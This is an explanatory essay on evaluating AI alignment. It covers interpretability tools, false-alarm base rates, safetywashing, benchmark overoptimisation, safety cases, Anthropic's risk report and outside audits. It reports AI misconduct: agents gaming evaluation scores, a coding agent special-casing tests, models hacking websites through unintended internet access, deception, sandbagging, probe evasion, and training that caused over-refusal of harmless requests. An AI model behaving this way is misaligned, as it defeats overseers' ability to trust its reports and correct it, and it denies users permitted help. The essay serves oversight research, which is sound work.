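In one example, Google's Gemma model had to explain code that included a random-number function. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The names of the two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled Gemma. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

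Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test three white-box tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which also describe activations in words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

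None of the tools made these predictions more accurate than predictions based on the conversation alone. This was true for both models under study, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the natural-language autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of cases.

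The same kinds of tools had helped to find planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because training on a narrow set of examples leaves a concept active in the model even when it is unrelated to the conversation. An auditor can then look for the concept that doesn't fit. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so no active concept looks out of place.

This result is limited because the tools could only read activations, not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The test also covers only behaviour that can be explained by editing a prompt, where an evaluator hardly needs a white-box tool. For example, the firm can hide the tests to find out whether the coding agent special-cases them because it can see them. Internal tools matter most when no edit can settle the question,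 such as whether an agent behaved well because it silently recognised a test. The tools' failure on the easier questions is a reason to doubt them on the harder ones, though it doesn't prove that they fail there.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same data predicted these changes equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

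Kane and colleagues' method has had some success with natural faults. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow training to change only a small part of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already has a hidden tendency to behave that way should learn the behaviour faster. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening from the original model. They also tested it on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When training could change 5% of the weights, the behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached when training could change all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model, the figure was zero. However, the evaluator must already suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often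 the method gives false alarms or misses a fault.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a measure catches 90% of the jobs on which the coding agent cheated and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The firm checks 1,000 jobs, and the agent cheated on 2% of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

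Only 18 of the 67 flagged jobs involved cheating, so a flag is right about 27% of the time. In general, if s is the share of faulty cases the measure catches, f the share of sound cases it wrongly flags and π the share of all cases that are faulty, the chance that a flag is right is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

On a test set in which half the jobs involved cheating, the same measure's flags would be right about 95% of the time. Reporting that figure would be truthful about the test set but badly misleading about ordinary use, where cheating is rarer. The measure is more useful for clearing jobs than for accusing the agent, since only 2 of the 933 unflagged jobs involved cheating.

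The calculation depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f, which researchers can measure only on sound cases. If a measure raises no false alarms on 20 sound cases, f could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about one flag in nine would be right. A collection of model organisms therefore needs many sound models as well as faulty ones.

Some popular scores hide false alarms. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Wang, Han and colleagues point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the program would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models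 they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Whether a safety score just measures ability

A more capable model usually does better on any test that requires knowledge or reasoning, including many tests of safety. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check for this.

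They first gave each model a single capability score, a weighted sum of its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71% for chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

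| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer, as judged by a model | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text games | −53% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

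For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Two benchmarks based on human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability about as strongly or more so, so they could hardly distinguish a better-aligned model from a more capable one. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. MASK later showed a similar pattern, with larger models more accurate but less honest.

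When the correlation is high, a higher score alone is poor evidence of better alignment, so an evaluator should compare models of similar ability. The benchmark may still be useful, because developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, and a correlation across models can't separate the effects of the two. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

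Wang and colleagues ran a later test of this kind on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The correlations depended on the scoring rule as well as the benchmark. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, seemed negatively related, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

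The benchmarks ranked the same models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, the lowest share of all. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as avoided if the agent tries and fails, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. AgentHarm scores agreed well with a separate test of whether models comply with disguised harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so this supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, but not of safety in general.

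### Whether the score survives training

A benchmark may measure alignment well until somebody trains a model to score well on it, just as a reward model becomes unreliable when a policy optimises it too hard. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce each of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in a small open-weight model.

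Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero.

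The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. To check whether the models had really improved, Chen and colleagues used tests that the agents had not been optimising. The highest-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten faults. Petri, when instructed to invent new situations, also detected less misconduct for almost every fault and conversation length. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

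Optimising a single benchmark worked much less well. One team of agents worked only on a test of prompt injection, in which a model must ignore instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but it closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made results on a third 11.9% worse.

Three more teams each optimised for a different benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. All three raised their scores on their chosen benchmark, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero. Many methods did well just by making the model refuse more requests. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, so the researchers had to use a separate check to reject such methods.

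Even with several benchmarks, the method with the highest score didn't always produce the best behaviour. Petri's judge gave the untrained model 7.5 for deception on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4 and the top method reduced it to 5.7, though the difference between the two methods is not significant. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, and they leave open whether the gains really level off.

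Their check for lost ability was also weak. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check missed these drops because the test was too small to detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving the method. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a better score by chance. None of the final reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

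In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the Petri alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so the score could no longer serve as an independent check. Gains in a controlled experiment also may not last outside it. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which the best method found by automated researchers worked about half as well on coding tasks as on mathematics, and the gains disappeared in production.

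White-box measures can lose their value in the same way. If developers train a model to get low scores from a deception probe, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to represent deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Keeping some probes out of training for the final check may not prevent this, because *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that a model can learn to evade probes it wasn't trained against. A low score on any probe is therefore weaker evidence if developers have trained the model against probes, and an evaluator should ask whether they have.

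## Combining the evidence into a judgement

By now the firm in the shipping example might have two good results for its coding agent: a clean record on 3,000 repair jobs and a deception probe that flagged nothing. The firm still has to combine them into one claim about the agent, such as how likely it is to have a serious fault. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them, but the firm can't apply it without knowing how often each test is wrong and whether the tests tend to be wrong in the same cases.

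### Two clean results

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of models like this one have a serious fault. Each of two tests misses 10% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows how many of 1,000 models remain after each clean result.

| Result so far | Faulty models left | Sound models left | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
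| One clean result | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Two, with independent errors | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |
| Two, where the second test misses half the faults the first missed | 10 | 722 | 1.4% |
| Two, with the same errors | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test catches nine in ten of the faulty models that passed the first, but if both tests make the same errors, the second result adds no information.

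The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault. A clean result multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is the miss rate divided by the share of sound models that pass. Here that is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The factor doesn't depend on the starting probability, so an evaluator can publish it and readers can apply it to their own. Someone who starts at 50% instead of 20% ends up at 9.5% after one clean result.

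The miss rate deserves the most suspicion, because researchers usually estimate it on model organisms, and natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If the first test actually misses half of all faults, 100 faulty models pass along with the 760 sound ones, and the chance of a fault after a clean result is 11.6%.

Suppose a model passes the first test but fails the second. If the tests' errors are independent, 18 faulty and 38 sound models would produce this pattern, so the chance of a fault is 32%, higher than before any testing. A summary that reported only "one pass out of two" would not show this increase.

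### What makes tests fail together

Tests tend to miss the same fault when they depend on the same assumption. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, fifty behavioural tests may provide little more evidence than one. Tests scored by the same judge model share that judge's mistakes. If researchers developed all their tools on the same few model organisms, the tools may all miss faults that arise differently from the ones in those organisms. Training can also link tests that used to be independent, for instance when developers train a model on tasks that resemble several of the benchmarks.

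Evaluators can measure part of this by running both tests on the same 100 faulty models. If each test misses ten of them and the errors are independent, about one model should pass both tests. If eight models pass both, the second test misses 80% of the faulty models that the first missed, and a second clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 2.6% to 2.2%. This check has the usual weakness of relying on planted faults. Two tests could make independent errors on planted faults and still both fail on a model that has learned to recognise tests.

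A new kind of evidence is therefore usually worth more than another test of the same kind.

### OpenAI's three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's measurements into three groups: fixed tests for known risks; observation during training, use inside the company and the simulated deployment described earlier; and adversarial auditing, in which investigators stress-test the model's alignment.

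Fixed tests, observation and audits have different limits. Developers can compare versions of a model by repeating fixed tests on each one, but the tests cover only the failures somebody thought of, and models may be able to distinguish them from real use. Observation shows what the model does in real work, but it may miss rare failures, and it can begin only once the model is in use. Auditors can find rare failures by searching for them, but the search doesn't show how often those failures happen in ordinary use.

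OpenAI's experience with its long-running model in 2026 shows why it helps to combine different kinds of evidence. Staff saw failures that the fixed tests had missed. According to OpenAI, this was partly because many safety controls check single actions. Each step of a long task could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. More tests of single actions would have missed the same kind of failure.

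Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But these same incidents had prompted the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch other failures. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. Several weeks of renewed use without any serious circumvention of the safeguards provided better evidence, though only under limited access.

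### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to combine many measurements into one conclusion about whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2.

Anthropic defines a particular computation as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*). This is a form of idealised judgement. Nobody fully understands a model's computations, so Anthropic has to argue indirectly.

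The company divides the risk by whether the misalignment is known and how widely it appears. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

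| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Two further claims are that the company has considered enough ways a catastrophe could happen, eight in all, and that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low.

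The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" combines four weaker claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely on each of two grounds, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones. It considers it somewhat unlikely on each of two others, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and how it trained the current models. Moving from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is like moving from 2.6% to 0.3% in the invented example, and is justified only if the four arguments can fail separately.

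The different pieces of evidence for a model's alignment are not entirely independent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't misbehave without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz points out, and Anthropic acknowledges, that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If the models can hide misconduct, that may explain both a reassuring history with earlier models and a good result in the latest assessment.

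Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent the harm, because if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it, the safeguards have probably failed too. This is a good objection, since the third factor in the product has to be estimated for a world in which the detection methods have already missed something. He also argues that having an answer to eight listed threats is little evidence about unlisted ones unless the eight were a held-out test set, meaning threats that Anthropic had not specifically prepared for. He cites an evaluation as a reason to doubt that the company would notice a problem. Models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review of its records.

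Anthropic itself lists several of these uncertainties, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Because of them, it rated the overall risk "low", although its claims taken together implied "very low". Anthropic was right to lower its confidence, but without numbers nobody can tell whether raising the rating one step was enough.

### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

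The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without independent access to the models or the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had previously judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research, it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

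The statement that an outside reviewer "agreed with the company" doesn't show whether the reviewer accepted the company's argument or only its conclusion. The difference matters because a correct conclusion can rest on a bad argument, and a developer that reuses that argument for its next model may reach a wrong conclusion.

### "Aligned" and "unable to do serious harm"

The coding agent may be harmless because it wants to do the work properly, or because a script compares every price with the tariff table before the code goes live. The firm can sell shipping safely in either case, so a lack of complaints does not show that the agent is aligned. If the firm removes the script on that evidence, and the script was what prevented harm, wrong prices could reach customers.

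The two claims need different evidence. To show that an agent is aligned with a written target, an evaluator has to show how it behaves when it could do otherwise. To show that it is unable to do serious harm, the evaluator can assume the worst about its aims and test what it could achieve. This is often easier, but the result may not hold for a more capable successor, even one with the same aims and alignment scores. A model can be close to the point where the result stops holding while its risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

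A claim that a model can't do something depends partly on assumptions about its alignment. A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model tries, so evaluators need some evidence that it isn't deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

### Writing the argument down

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about risk, with each assumption stated so that others can challenge it. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star". The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation safety cases will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

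A very small safety case for the coding agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent special-cases tests without saying so in fewer than one in 1,000 repair jobs | No violation in 3,000 randomly chosen jobs | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| It is not hiding a different aim | A probe flagged none of its reports | The probe works on lies that come from ordinary training |
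| It can't cause a customer to pay a wrong price | A script rejects any function that departs from the tariff table | The agent can't change the script or the table |

The first two rows support a claim about alignment, and the third supports a claim about harm. Someone who doubts the probe can see that the third row doesn't depend on it. The format also shows what evidence is missing. Nothing in the table concerns leaked customer records, for example, so the firm can't claim that the agent is safe in general.

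Setting an argument out like this doesn't make its assumptions true. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. In Cotra's view, companies' present claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

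The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an assumption in a safety case is a hypothesis, and an investigator could use the table above to decide where to start. But Cotra is right that a tidy document can make people seem to know more than they do. In the example, the evidence for the second row would be weak however well the firm presented it.

### Letting outsiders check

A developer that measures its own model chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms for Apollo, quoting the announcements, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment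 Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and conversations with researchers | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents |
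| Publication | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | One report. OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because if a model could plan subversion undetectably, the absence of any known attempt would be much weaker evidence. Apollo's argument therefore depends on one claim, much as Anthropic's does, and its work on the fourth claim will probably matter most.

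Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz criticises the pilots for this limit, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to embed evaluators with employee-level access. He still welcomes the pilots as a step forward with credible partners.

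The rule about internal-only models is a serious restriction because a developer may use its most capable model only inside the company. The public would then learn nothing from Transluce about the model with the most opportunity to do harm there. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

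Evaluators who get more access can also end up publishing less of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them. METR's October review of the misalignment argument appeared without redactions, but its reviewers had seen far less, so neither arrangement gave the public both a thorough investigation and the means to check it.

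### A measurement that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI based this decision on a measurement of something other than approval, whereas in 2025, despite some testers' unease, it had launched a GPT-4o update that users liked.

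OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

If a developer tests one version after another until one passes, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. In the invented example, a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing a test. If a developer produces ten faulty versions and the chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Real improvements between versions would change these odds. The possibility of a lucky pass is a reason to publish the failures along with the pass, and to run a final test that nobody used while fixing the model. It doesn't imply that OpenAI should have released the earlier model.

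### Questions for a reader of an alignment report

1. Does the report claim that the model is aligned with a written target, or only that it can't do serious harm?
2. Did the evaluators test the same model, tools and kinds of task that people will use?
3. How many known faults did each test miss, and how many sound models did it flag?
4. Which assumption, if false, would make most of the tests fail together?
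5. Did the developer train the model on these tests, or on the judge or probe that scored them?
6. How many earlier versions failed?
7. What did outside reviewers see, and what did the developer refuse to show them or remove from their report?
8. Which result would have stopped the release, and did anyone write it down before testing began?
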